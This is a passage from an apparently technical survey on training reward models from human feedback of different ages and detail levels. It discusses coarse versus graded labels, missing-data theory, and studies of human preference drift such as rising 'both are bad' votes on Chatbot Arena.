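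Another remedy is to improve the model. With separate length coefficients for chat and code, the model in the example is well specified and needs no weights. Hughes and colleagues give a parallel from a hypothetical epidemiological study of cannabis use and depression among teenagers. Mothers' substance use affects both their children's depression and the chance that the children's cannabis use goes unrecorded. Including the mothers' substance use in an analysis of complete records removes the bias.

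A large language model can easily tell code from chat, so a real reward model could learn both effects of length. Ge and colleagues argue that modern models are expressive enough to be approximately well specified. Gogolashvili and colleagues are more cautious. They study kernel ridge regression, which can fit anything from straight lines to very flexible curves, and prove that even flexible versions converge to the best approximation for the training mix when the model can't represent the truth. They agree that greater flexibility narrows the gap.

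Making a reward model more flexible cannot make up for information missing from its inputs. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe a case in which medical experts ask about specialised topics and like answers full of jargon, while ordinary users do neither. A reward model given only the text cannot distinguish the two groups, so it learns an average of their preferences, weighted by how often each group appears in the training data. If a developer switches from expert annotators to the general public, training only on recent feedback shifts that average even if no individual's preferences have changed.

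It is also uncertain how well weighting works in large neural networks. Gogolashvili and colleagues discuss experiments by Byrd and Lipton in which weights affected a neural classifier early in training but had less and less effect once the network had separated the two classes. Driss and colleagues did improve reward models with learned weights, but they stopped training early.

### Detailed labels whose presence depends on the judgement

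So far, whether an item had a detailed label depended only on its features. Hughes and colleagues state the general rule that, for most regression models, using only complete records is unbiased if the chance that a record is complete does not depend on the outcome, given the covariates. Bartlett, Carpenter and colleagues (2014) point out in *Improving upon the efficiency of complete case analysis when covariates are MNAR* that this can hold even when the chance that an input is missing depends on its own unseen value. For example, if a company fails to log very long conversations, it can still learn from the remaining ones how people judge a conversation of a given length.

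Leaving out older, coarser feedback can bias a reward model when the judgement itself affects whether a detailed label exists. Suppose that grading is optional, and that half of the annotators who prefer B find it much better and half find it slightly better. If 80% of the first group add a grade but only 30% of the second do, then 73% of the recorded grades will be "much better", and collecting more labels in the same way will not correct this.

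Heitjan and Rubin (1991), in *Ignorability and Coarse Data*, set out when an analyst can combine exact and coarse observations without modelling why some of them are coarse. They treat a coarse observation as a set of values that contains the exact one. A rounded number is such a set, and so is a missing value, which could be anything. In the same way, the old label "B is better" stands for the set {slightly better, better, much better}. Data are **coarsened at random** if, for every set U that the analyst observes,

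P(observing U | exact value f) is the same for every f in U.

For preferences, this means an annotator who found B slightly better was just as likely to leave only a plain "B" as one who found it much better. The condition has to hold among items with the same recorded features. Heitjan and Rubin also require the parameters describing the preferences to be distinct from those describing the coarsening. If both conditions hold, the developer can fit one model to all the data. A recent item contributes the probability of its exact grade, and an old item contributes the combined probability of the three grades its label allows.

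A switch to a new form on a fixed date can satisfy this condition, because everyone before the switch gave only a plain choice, however strongly they felt. Such a switch resembles a stricter condition called coarsening completely at random. *Ignorability in Statistical and Probabilistic Inference* (Jaeger, 2011) describes it as a two-step procedure in which someone divides all possible values into sets without regard to the true value, then reports the set that contains it. The old form divides preferences into "A is better" and "B is better", while the new one puts each grade in its own set. Jaeger argues that the stricter condition is often the most reasonable one to assume, because only it matches procedures that are robust in a natural sense. Optional grades break both conditions, because people who feel strongly are more likely to give a grade.

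Coarsening at random justifies using the coarse labels, but discarding them can still bias the reward model. In one of Jaeger's examples, doctors give every patient one medical test and give a second only to those who test positive on the first. The data are coarsened at random because the recorded first result fully explains why the second is missing. But an analyst who keeps only patients with both results would find that everyone tested positive on the first test. Similarly, if a feedback form asks for a critique only after a thumbs-down, a developer who trains only on critiqued answers discards every answer that people liked.

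### Judgements that have changed

If people now judge the same answers differently, and the reward model is meant to reflect current judgments, the old labels reflect an outdated standard. Suppose annotators preferred the longer answer in 60% of 100,000 old comparisons but prefer it in 55% of similar comparisons today. Pooling the old labels with 10,000 new ones gives an estimate of 59.5%, which is 4.5 points too high. Its standard error of 0.15 points makes it look far more reliable than it is. Training on only the new labels gives an estimate centred on the correct 55%, with a standard error of 0.5 points.

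A smaller change could still leave pooling ahead, because the old labels reduce random error. Let δ be the size of the change, s the share of old labels in the pool, and SE the standard error of the recent-only estimate. Pooling with equal weights has a bias of sδ. Adding the square of that bias to the pooled estimate's variance, and comparing the total with the variance of the recent-only estimate, shows that recent-only training has the lower expected squared error when

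δ > SE / √s.

In the example, s is 0.91 and SE is 0.5 percentage points, so the threshold is about 0.52 points. If preferences have shifted by more than that, the 10,000 recent labels are better on their own. With only 100 recent labels, SE would be 5 points, and equal pooling would be better unless preferences had shifted by more than about 5 points. The case for discarding old labels therefore grows stronger as recent labels accumulate. This comparison covers only counting old labels fully or not at all, and giving them a smaller weight can work better than either.

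Older judgements can be closer to the target than recent ones. If a company moves its annotation from many countries to one but serves users worldwide, its older labels may represent those users better. When the mix of items changes at the same time as the judgements, training only on recent labels removes the outdated standard but may still produce the wrong compromise for the target.

Thin coverage, misspecification and changed standards can look alike from the outside. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well reward models transfer between datasets that are all supposed to measure the same broad quality, such as helpfulness. The reference models were 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 trained directly on each dataset's original labels. The datasets included Anthropic's older helpfulness comparisons and NVIDIA's newer, graded HelpSteer3-Preference.

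| Trained on | Accuracy on HelpSteer3-Preference | Accuracy on Anthropic's data |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 79.3% | 61.0% |
| Anthropic's data | 67.8% | 72.6% |

Each reward model was about 12 percentage points less accurate on the other dataset's test set than the model trained on that dataset. A developer who discarded either the older or the newer dataset would therefore lose a lot of accuracy on conversations like those in the discarded one. Le and colleagues did not test a model trained on both datasets.

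The causes remain unclear because the datasets differ in several ways. The preferred answers average 389 tokens (words or parts of words) in the newer dataset and 56 in the older one. The prompts, the models that wrote the answers and the annotation rules also differ, and Le and colleagues state that their results cannot separate these factors. The cause affects what to do with the older data. Thin coverage is a reason to keep it, a misspecified model calls for reweighting or a better model, and changed standards may justify discarding it.

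### Why weighting cannot make up for age

Weighting can often correct for missing data if every kind of item has some chance of being complete. The analyst weights each complete item by the inverse of its propensity, the probability that it received a label. In Bhaskaran and Smeeth's blood-pressure example, 20% of young patients without heart disease had a reading, so each of those readings would count five times, once for the patient measured and four times for patients without a reading.

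This scheme fails when a new feedback form is introduced. The propensity of a detailed label was 0 before the switch and 1 afterwards, so each recent item represents only itself and none of the older items. The scheme requires what statisticians call overlap, or positivity, which means that every kind of item must have a chance above zero of being observed.

A developer can create apparent overlap by leaving the date out of the propensity calculation. In the pooled data from the length example, 200 of the 8,300 chat comparisons are recent, so their propensity is 2.4% and each recent one would count 41.5 times. For code, 800 of 1,700 are recent, and each of those would count about 2.1 times. The weighted recent items then have the same mix of tasks as the whole collection, so they show how recent annotators would grade a collection with that mix. To treat the result as the grades earlier annotators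 would have given, the developer must assume that grades within each task don't depend on the date.

Old coarse labels give only a range for the average grade that annotators would have given. Suppose that earlier annotators preferred B in 60% of old pairs and A in the rest. On a scale from −3 (A much better) to 3 (B much better), without ties, their average grade could have been as low as 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−3) = −0.6, if every preference for B was slight and every preference for A strong, or as high as 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × (−1) = 1.4, if the reverse was true. The developer can partly test whether preferences have stayed stable by reducing recent grades to plain choices and comparing them with old choices on similar pairs. A match would suggest that people still favour the same answers, but it would not show whether the earlier annotators would have graded their preferences as strongly as recent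 ones did.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how reward models perform without overlap between groups of annotators, rather than between periods. In Anthropic's original data, one set of prompts has labels for helpfulness and another has labels for harmlessness. The researchers used a version with added synthetic labels to check how well reward models predicted the judgements missing from the original, such as which answer to a harmful request is more helpful. They compared three designs, all of which received the annotator's objective along with the text. When each objective appeared only with its own kind of prompt in the training data, accuracy on the missing combinations was just below 55% for all three, not far above guessing. Accuracy improved in every design as the training data included more mixed combinations. A reward model given the date of each label would have the same difficulty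 if each period had its own prompts and its own form of feedback.

To fill the gap, the developer must either assume that standards have been stable or collect a double-annotated sample, in which people today grade a random selection of old items. Such a sample shows which detailed grades go with each old coarse label and how often today's annotators reverse the earlier choice. Some reversals would occur even if standards had not changed, because two people judging on the same day often disagree, so the developer also needs to know the ordinary rate of disagreement. Even then, the new grades show how people judge the old answers now, which is enough for a reward model that has to predict present-day judgements, but they don't show what grades the earlier annotators would have given.

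## What detailed labels add to simple comparisons

Training only on recent feedback discards many coarse labels and keeps a smaller number of detailed ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends partly on how much more a reward model can learn from each detailed label than from each coarse one.

### The same vote for a typo and a dangerous mistake

Suppose 95 of 100 annotators prefer an answer with a spelling mistake corrected to the original, and on another prompt, 95 of 100 prefer accurate medical advice to advice that could injure someone. The Bradley–Terry model gives both pairs the same score gap, ln(95/5), or about 2.9. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, use a similar contrast to argue that developers who ask only which answer is better collect the wrong kind of feedback.

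The size of the gap matters because improving a language model on some prompts can make it worse on others. When Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out examples during a DPO run, the average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the examples rose. If both gaps are 2.9, nothing in training favors the medical answer over the spelling when improving one makes the other worse.

A vote also doesn't record people's reasons. The 95 annotators may have spotted the dangerous advice, or they may have liked the other answer's layout. A correctness score or a critique could show which for a single pair, whereas a reward model trained on choices has to infer the reasons from many pairs.

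Whitfill and Slocum prove that collecting more choices cannot always solve the problem. Two people can agree on the better answer to every prompt but disagree about which prompts matter most. Their choices produce identical datasets, so any training method gives both the same model, even if they want different ones. The proof treats choices as fixed, so it does not rule out inferring strength from how often people disagree, as the Bradley–Terry model does. Whitfill and Slocum reply that people can be nearly unanimous about something trivial, as in the spelling example.

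Five annotators stated how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other, as an alternative to simply choosing between them. They made over 25,000 such judgements and said this took 6–10% longer than choosing. In a small test, the annotators chose between two models that differed on only three prompts. Training on the amounts favoured the model they preferred in 90% of cases, compared with 83% for training on choices.

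In full-scale training, the model trained on amounts favoured the preferred answer 51.6% of the time, barely more than the 51.1% for the model trained on choices. The gap widened to 56.7% against 52.8% when the researchers weighted each pair by willingness to pay. The model trained on amounts did worse on style. The extra detail mainly shifted training toward the pairs that people cared about.

Ordinary grades provide only part of this information, because "much better" is not a fixed multiple of "slightly better" and may not matter equally on every prompt.

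### Grades as estimates of a vote share

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, give grades a numerical meaning. They treat each label as a number Z between 0 and 1 that estimates the share of people who would prefer answer A. "A is better" counts as 1, "A is slightly better" as 0.75 and a tie as 0.5. Their one assumption is that, for any pair, the labels average out to the true share:

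E[Z | prompt, A, B] = P(A preferred to B).

They call this the wisdom of the crowd, after a competition in which 787 guesses at an ox's weight averaged 1,197 pounds, one pound below the true figure. The reward model then minimises

−Z log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − (1 − Z) log σ(r(B) − r(A)),

which is the usual Bradley–Terry loss when Z is 0 or 1.

Suppose 80% of people prefer A. If annotators can only choose a winner, 80% of labels are 1 and 20% are 0, with a variance of 0.16. If they can also declare a tie, the labels could be 60% ones and 40% halves, which have the same average but a variance of 0.06. With five evenly spaced levels, the labels could be 20% ones and 80% three-quarters, and the variance falls to 0.01. In this best case, one five-level label is as informative about the pair as 16 winner-only labels, but real annotators would scatter their labels more widely.

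Liu and colleagues prove that, under their assumption, finer labels leave the expected loss unchanged and never increase the Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily a class of models can fit random noise. A reward model trained on finer labels should therefore overfit less, though the theorem does not show by how much. Because the expected loss is unchanged, enough simple comparisons would lead to the same reward model. In this theory, old coarse labels are noisy but unbiased, which is a reason to keep them.

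The theory doesn't account for stakes, however, so the correct label for both the spelling pair and the medical pair is 0.95. NVIDIA, by contrast, defines "much better" by the quality of the answers rather than by how many people prefer each one. Liu and colleagues suggest rewriting annotation guidelines so that each grade refers to a share of the population.

To test the theory, they used a large reward model to generate labels that satisfied the assumption exactly, then trained two small reward models on those labels. The table gives the small models' accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of about 3,000 pairs of answers in which the better answer is known.

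| Training labels | Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain choices | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact share | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from allowing ties. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, all the differences were about half a point or less, so a developer who tested only on such pairs could have missed the benefit.

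In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues varied the share of ties while keeping the total at 32,768 pairs. With a quarter of the pairs tied, Gemma's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 84.9%, while Llama's stayed at about 77%. Larger shares improved Gemma's accuracy on held-out pairs but not on RewardBench. Training on ties alone failed, since a reward model can fit every tie by giving all answers the same score. These results suggest that the many developers who discard ties lose some useful data.

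Human annotators' grades may not be as evenly spaced as Liu and colleagues' numbers. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) estimate the spacing from the data. Their method divides the possible gaps between two responses' scores into one interval per grade, and training adjusts both the scores and the interval boundaries to make the recorded grades likely. Using NVIDIA's human grades from HelpSteer2, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that made 282 errors on RewardBench, compared with 433 for one trained only on which response was preferred.

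Other ways of using the grades sometimes worked just as well. Afsharrad and colleagues compared several across two datasets, three starting models and two benchmarks, and the best version of their method came first in 7 of the 12 comparisons. For a developer with labels from different periods, the method's main advantage may be that it tolerates shifts in the grading scale. When the researchers shifted the grades by one level, accuracy hardly changed because the boundaries could move too.

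### Ratings and preferences for the same answers

NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 data allow a direct comparison of label formats, because the same annotators rated both answers in each pair and then recorded a graded preference. Wang and colleagues trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on each format. For the graded preferences, they multiplied each pair's Bradley–Terry loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to the strength of the preference, which has the same effect as repeating the stronger pairs in the training data.

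| Training labels | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Plain choices | 91.5 |
| Choices weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| All five attribute ratings | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness ratings alone | 93.0 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then plain choices | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then weighted choices | 93.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses the strength of preferences. Combining the formats worked best, but only with weighted choices. Extrapolating from the ratings-only model through the combined one then raised the score to 94.1. With about 3,000 test pairs, a difference of half a point could easily be due to chance. The gain of 2.2 points from plain choices to the best combination without extrapolation is more convincing.

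Written reasons did not help. A model trained to write a justification before naming the better answer scored 88.1, while one trained only to name the better answer scored 90.0. Wang and colleagues suspect that a model can learn the reasons for people's preferences more effectively from their choices than from their explanations. They also caution that they had only about 6,600 training tasks and the annotators wrote in free form. An annotator can also write a flawed critique to support a correct choice.

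### What accurate rating gaps can gain

Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, analyse how much a language model can gain if each comparison comes with a rating gap, the chosen answer's rating minus the rejected one's. One of their methods changes the DPO loss to

−log σ(βΔ − (β/β₁)g).

Here g is the rating gap, and Δ is the increase in the chosen answer's log-probability over training minus the increase in the rejected answer's. DPO already uses the setting β. The new setting, β₁, controls how heavily training relies on the ratings, and smaller values make it rely on them more.

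If the developer sets β₁ correctly, the model's shortfall from the best possible one is at most proportional to

√min(E_choices, E_ratings).

E_ratings is the average squared error of the rating gaps. E_choices is an error term for learning from choices alone, and it shrinks in proportion to the number of comparisons. The guarantee is as good as the better of the two sources. Inaccurate ratings can help when comparisons are scarce, but a systematic error in the ratings does not shrink as a developer collects more pairs, so the choices eventually become the better source.

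Viano and colleagues obtain a stronger result for a second method, which assumes that rating errors are random and average zero. If R is the largest possible reward and V is the variance of the errors, the bound on the shortfall contains the factor

√min(e^R × R², R² + V).

The exponential comes from learning from choices alone. People pick the better answer 99.3% of the time at a score gap of 5 and 99.8% of the time at a gap of 6. It takes hundreds of choices to distinguish these gaps, whereas an accurate rating shows the difference directly. For R = 5 and V = 1, the two terms are about 3,700 and 26. These are worst-case limits, so they do not mean that one rating replaces 140 choices. If V were above about 3,700, the ratings would not improve the bound.

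In practice, a developer has to guess how accurate the ratings are. When the researchers swapped the two answers' ratings in up to 30% of pairs, a model trained on the assumption that the ratings were highly accurate quickly got worse, while one trained assuming lower accuracy was almost unaffected. GPT-4 supplied the ratings and another language model judged the results, so the experiments do not show how much human ratings would help.

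### When ratings and choices conflict

Ratings and pairwise choices can favor different answers. In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), 13 crowdworkers rated single answers from 1 to 7, and another 13 chose between the same answers in pairs, with ties allowed. For 500 pairs, the researchers compared which answer was rated higher with which one the majority chose. The results matched in 41% of pairs. In 45%, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, and in 14% they gave opposite winners.

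Some of this conflict is ordinary disagreement between people. Among workers who all chose between answers, one worker's choices matched the majority of three others only 63% of the time, counting half a match when just one side called a tie. Seeing the other answer may also affect ratings. When Bansal and colleagues collected ratings of two answers shown together, those ratings conflicted with the single-answer ratings in 58% of pairs.

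The agreement was much closer in HelpSteer2, where the same annotators gave both kinds of label while seeing both answers. The difference in helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the graded preference. But the annotators had just rated the answers, so they may have tried to make their preferences consistent with the ratings.

The conflict can distort tests of which labels are better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on choices, both from GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people judged the results by choosing between answers, the choice-trained model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained one by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the gains were about 4 and 5 points respectively. A developer who compares old and new labels on a test set in the new format may therefore favour the new labels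 just because their format matches the test.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) later found the same kind of conflict in AI judges. Every model tested often gave scores to individual answers that conflicted with its comparisons between them, especially on harder items. Human annotators also had trouble keeping their preferences consistent, but the study tested their judgements in general and did not repeat Bansal and colleagues' comparison.

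Part of the problem is that raters use scales unevenly. In Bansal and colleagues' data, people gave many answers a perfect 7, while GPT-3.5 did so less than 5% of the time. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), two AI judges gave even rejected answers an average of 7 to 8 out of 10. Squared-error training also treats equal steps on a scale as equal, though they can represent different changes in quality. In Wang and colleagues' guide for HelpSteer2, moving from 1 to 2 for correctness means going from mostly wrong to a mixture of right and wrong, while moving from 3 to 4 means supplying a little missing information.

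Coarse labels can be more reliable than comparisons. In *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), five annotators agreed 77% of the time when marking single AI-generated videos as pass or fail, but 55% of the time when comparing two. Agreement was still higher for pass-or-fail labels after a correction for chance. Defects such as a deformed body may be easier to mark as pass or fail than the overall quality of a chatbot's answer, but the result is a reason not to assume that older thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels are worse just because they are simple.

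### How many detailed labels could outweigh the coarse ones

Detailed labels do not always take much longer to collect. Asking annotators for a willingness to pay added at most a tenth to annotation time, and rating can take less work than comparing when a prompt has many answers. *HelpSteer* (2023) points out that the number of ratings grows linearly with the number of answers while the number of comparisons grows quadratically, so ten answers need 10 ratings or 45 comparisons. The effort of making labels reliable is often what keeps datasets small. NVIDIA collected several judgements of most HelpSteer2 pairs and, after filtering them, had 7,118 pairs with usable preferences.

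Detailed labels tend to help less as the number of comparisons grows. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta required a larger gap between the reward model's scores for two answers when raters' preference was stronger. This made the model more accurate on clearly different answers but also pushed its scores to extremes. Meta dropped the requirement for Llama 3 because, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the improvement diminished with more data.

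Critiques show a similar pattern. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) trained reward models on 5,000 to 200,000 comparisons, with or without critiques written by a language model. The critiques helped most with 5,000 to 50,000 comparisons, and most of the benefit was gone at 200,000. Critiques from GPT-4, a stronger model, helped far more, and a reward model trained on 5,000 comparisons with them outperformed one trained on 200,000 without critiques. This 40-to-1 ratio probably overstates the value of detail alone, because GPT-4 could add knowledge that the original annotators lacked.

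Whitfill and Slocum's simulation suggests a lower ratio, with each detailed label worth about seven plain choices. They used a reward model as the judge and trained one language model on its exact score differences and another on its choices alone. The first did better after 2,000 training steps than the second did after 14,000. Human judgements of strength are much noisier than a computer's exact scores, so the ratio for human labels may well be lower.

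Comparisons between existing datasets can make detailed labels look more valuable than they are. Wang and colleagues report that reward models trained on HelpSteer2 scored above 80% on RewardBench's hardest chat questions, while models trained on Anthropic's much larger set of plain comparisons did not pass 60%. Models trained on the original HelpSteer, which has the same five ratings as HelpSteer2, did not pass 60% either, so detailed labels alone cannot explain the difference. Better answers and more careful annotation probably matter more.

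If a detailed label contains as much information as seven plain labels, about 14,000 detailed labels contain as much as 100,000 plain ones. With more than 14,000, a developer's detailed set contains more information than the plain set. But a developer with only 14,000 would lose half of the total information by discarding the older, plain labels.

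## How far human judgements of AI answers change over time

Old labels can help a reward model only if people would still judge the same answers in much the same way. When recent labels differ from older ones, people's preferences may have changed, but it may also be that different people are judging, or that the form or instructions have changed. The difference may also be noise, because people often give different judgements when they judge the same thing twice.

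### Four reasons why labels differ between periods

Using AI can change what people prefer. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a study in which people talked with a chatbot or a person and said whom they would choose to share a personal matter with. After a month of daily AI use, the proportion choosing a human had fallen from 82.1% to 76.5%. Among people assigned to personal conversations it fell by about 10 points, significantly more than among those assigned to impersonal ones. Because the study measured people's choice of conversation partner, it does not show how their ratings of a fixed answer would change.

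Adding an annotator can change the average label even if nobody changes their mind. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator joined two others for the third round of labelling. The new annotator marked 66.7% of items as containing stigma, while the returning annotators marked 30.0% and 24.7%. Including the new annotator raised the average from about 27% to about 40%.

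Human judgements can appear to change because the voting options changed. On 29 April 2023, the comparison website Chatbot Arena added a button for "both are bad". Before then, a visitor who disliked both answers had to pick a winner, call a tie or leave without voting. Anyone comparing ties before and after that date might mistake the effect of the button for a change in taste.

Noise is easiest to recognise when annotators judge some items twice without knowing it. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) used this method to study a writing habit that some readers find annoying. Two annotators each judged 80 items twice; one gave the same label both times to 61 and the other to 67. The first annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four from "annoying" to something else. Pure noise should produce about as many changes in each direction, whereas a lasting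 shift in standards should make one direction more common.

The second annotator's rate of "annoying" labels for papers from 2026 rose from 5.6% in one batch to 10.0% in another, labelled on a different day, but stayed flat within each batch. Because the researchers had shuffled the items, the jump affected all groups of papers similarly, so it distorted the overall rate more than the comparisons between groups.

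The clearest way to test for preference drift would be to have the same people judge the same answers on the same form at different times, and check whether their judgements move in one direction. No large public dataset of AI feedback meets all these conditions, but Chatbot Arena's votes come fairly close.

### Harsher votes on unchanged models

Visitors to Chatbot Arena type a prompt, read answers from two models and vote for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1,260,967 of these votes from May 2023 to August 2024. It used only models that should have stayed the same throughout, because the vendor offered them as fixed, dated versions or because their parameters were public. This left 2,231 pairs of models.

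The researchers estimated how votes on the same pair changed:

P("both are bad") = α(pair) + β × months since May 2023.

Here α(pair) is the pair's baseline, which accounts for how good its two models are, and β is the monthly change shared across pairs. Only changes in the votes on a given pair affect β, so an influx of weaker models would not raise it.

The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the whole period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. By August 2024, the estimated share for a given pair was 17.8 points higher than in May 2023. Most pairs were on the site for only a few months, so this estimate comes from linking many overlapping pairs. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes both in May–October 2023 and in February–August 2024. The share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average.

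The researchers repeated the estimate in many ways to test other explanations.

| Votes compared | Monthly rise in "both are bad" (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All votes on unchanged pairs | 1.71 |
| January to August 2024 only | 1.91 |
| Adjusted for prompt language, subject and difficulty | 1.63 |
| Easy, single-turn prompts in English | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models | 1.41 |
| Models with public parameters | 2.12 |
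| Models whose answers kept a stable length | 1.16 |
| Within periods between major interface changes | 2.61 |
| Within periods between any interface changes | 1.03 |
| Same voter over time | 1.90 |
| Same voter on the same pair of models | 2.30 |
| First recorded votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

Harder questions could have made the same models look worse, but adjusting for the recorded features of prompts barely changed the estimate. Unrecorded features are harder to rule out because the public log doesn't include prompts or answers. Chen and colleagues calculated that selection on unrecorded features would have to be 36 times as strong as selection on recorded ones to explain the whole rise. This assumes that even a complete description of the prompts would explain only 2.6% of the variation in votes. If it could explain 10%, selection on unrecorded features would have to be 2.7 times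 as strong.

The missing text also means that the study held the models fixed but not the answers. Its closest approximation to repeated questions was a set of prompts flagged as recurring often. "Both are bad" rose by 1.61 points a month on these prompts, but the standard error was 0.96, so the result is also compatible with no rise.

Companies could have caused the rise by changing how they run supposedly fixed models, for instance by adding hidden instructions. Such changes often affect answer length, so the rise among models with stable answer lengths is evidence against this explanation. The site's operators also changed the voting page 56 times, but the rise continued between those changes, and the jumps at the eleven largest changes were no bigger on average than jumps at arbitrary dates.

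Turnover among voters cannot easily explain the whole rise either. Chen and colleagues followed 24,508 voters for at least a month and found that they became harsher. The 1,292 voters who voted on the same pair of models more than a month apart also became harsher. Newcomers contributed to the rise too, because those who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote.

However, the log identifies voters by network address, so tracking the "same voter" is only approximate. Colleagues in an office can appear as one person, and someone who votes from home and from work can appear as two. If new people started voting from an address already in the log, some turnover among voters would look like a change in one voter's judgements. An apparent first vote may also come from someone who has used the site before from another address.

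Even if the same people did become harsher, their votes alone cannot show whether they raised their standards or noticed more mistakes. Suppose a voter scores one answer 6 out of 10 and the other 4, and accepts any answer that scores at least 5. The voter picks the first answer. If the voter's minimum rises to 7, the vote becomes "both are bad". The vote changes in the same way if the minimum stays at 5 but the voter notices more mistakes and now scores the answers 4 and 2.

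Better AI may have raised voters' expectations, but the study could not test this directly. The average rating of the models on the site rose in almost a straight line, so its effect cannot be separated from that of anything else that grew steadily over the same months. Voters who had just seen a strong model were not harsher in their next verdict, which suggests that any effect of exposure builds up slowly.

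"Both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes on the site in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, including votes on new models. Yet the models improved over that time, and a typical one from the final month would be expected to score 78% against a typical one from the first month, counting ties as half a win. A company that tracked only the overall approval rate could have concluded that its models had made no progress.

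Arena's voters chose to visit a site for comparing AI models, and they may have followed the field more closely than most people. The log ends in August 2024, so we can't tell from it whether voters have kept getting harsher at the same rate.

### Choices between answers were steadier

The additional "both are bad" votes replaced votes for one of the two answers, while the share of ties hardly changed. Among people who picked an answer, the preference for the stronger model was steadier. In 2024, the stronger model's share of these votes changed by 0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points over the same months.

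The stronger model's share was less steady in 2023. It fell in the first months, at one point to 9.4 points below its May level, and from December onward it stayed 4 to 6 points below that level. Chen and colleagues note that these early months had few votes and few models, but they do not explain the fall. Voters may have become less able to tell the answers apart, or they may have begun picking a winner in different kinds of comparison.

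A fall of this size would affect the size of a preference more than its direction. If the share preferring the stronger model drops from 72% to 67%, the Bradley–Terry score gap shrinks from about 0.94 to 0.71, but the stronger model stays ahead. A reward model trained on the older choices would still rank the two models correctly but overstate the difference between them.

The Arena results suggest that comparisons between answers may stay accurate for longer than absolute ratings. A person can still prefer the same one of two answers even if they no longer find either acceptable. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels and pass-or-fail judgements depend directly on what people find acceptable, as do many detailed labels, such as a helpfulness score from 0 to 4. A 2023 choice between two answers could therefore be a better guide to today's preferences than a set of attribute scores collected on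 the same day.

This is an inference, because Arena's voters did not score separate attributes. The average could also have stayed steady because opposing changes cancelled out, such as a growing preference for short answers on one topic and long ones on another. It also covers only the pairs on which voters picked a winner, so how they would have chosen between two answers they rejected is unknown.

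The difference between two ratings may change less over time than the ratings themselves. If an annotator once gave two answers 4 and 2 and would now give them 3 and 1, the gap is still 2. The gap stays the same only if the annotator has become equally strict about both answers and neither score has reached the end of the scale. If the lowest score is 0, answers that once got 2 and 0 might now get 1 and 0, which halves the gap.

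Judgements on Arena changed fast enough to matter for training data. If a developer has 10,000 recent votes and 100,000 older ones, they might want to estimate how often people now reject both answers. At a rate of about 17%, the recent votes alone give a standard error of 0.38 percentage points. Pooling all the votes equally gives a worse estimate if the rate has changed by more than about 0.39 points between the two periods. At 1.71 points a month, the rate changes that much in about a week.

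For choices between answers, the equivalent limit is about 0.5 points. Arena's 2024 data are compatible with a total change of up to 1.9 points in either direction over seven months, so the change could have exceeded that limit. The data show that choices were much steadier than verdicts of "both are bad", but they don't show that a developer with this many recent votes could pool choices from different months without bias.

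The rise was similar across models, so a developer can use votes on some fixed models to correct absolute verdicts on others. But part of the change may be worth keeping, because if people now need more from an AI system, a reward model meant to reflect current judgements should be stricter too.

### Judging the same thing twice

In several smaller studies, people repeated a judgement after a few days or weeks. The results show how much of the difference between old and new labels could be noise, though not all of the studies concern AI answers.

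The largest study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The analysis covered the 404 participants who completed at least three valid sessions, on average about 45 hours apart. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, and six of the pairs came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients and their details to make the repeats harder to recognise.

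In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers at Duke University rate a human-written research idea twice, a median of 23 days apart. The idea each researcher rated came from a recent paper in their field and appeared among six ideas written by AI.

Two studies concern chatbot answers directly. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on personal information about the participant. Ten participants judged a total of 75 pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. In *Position* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues searched the existing PRISM dataset for people who had rated the same exchange more than once.

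In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026), eight people rated their everyday chatbot conversations, then rated 71 of them again about 44 hours later. A browser extension asked for the second rating when an email suggested the person might have acted on the chatbot's answer.

| Study | Result of judging again | Evidence of a shared direction |
|---|---|---|
| Keswani and colleagues | People departed from their usual choice 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair | None reported for the choices |
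| Zhang and colleagues | Average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10 | Not statistically significant |
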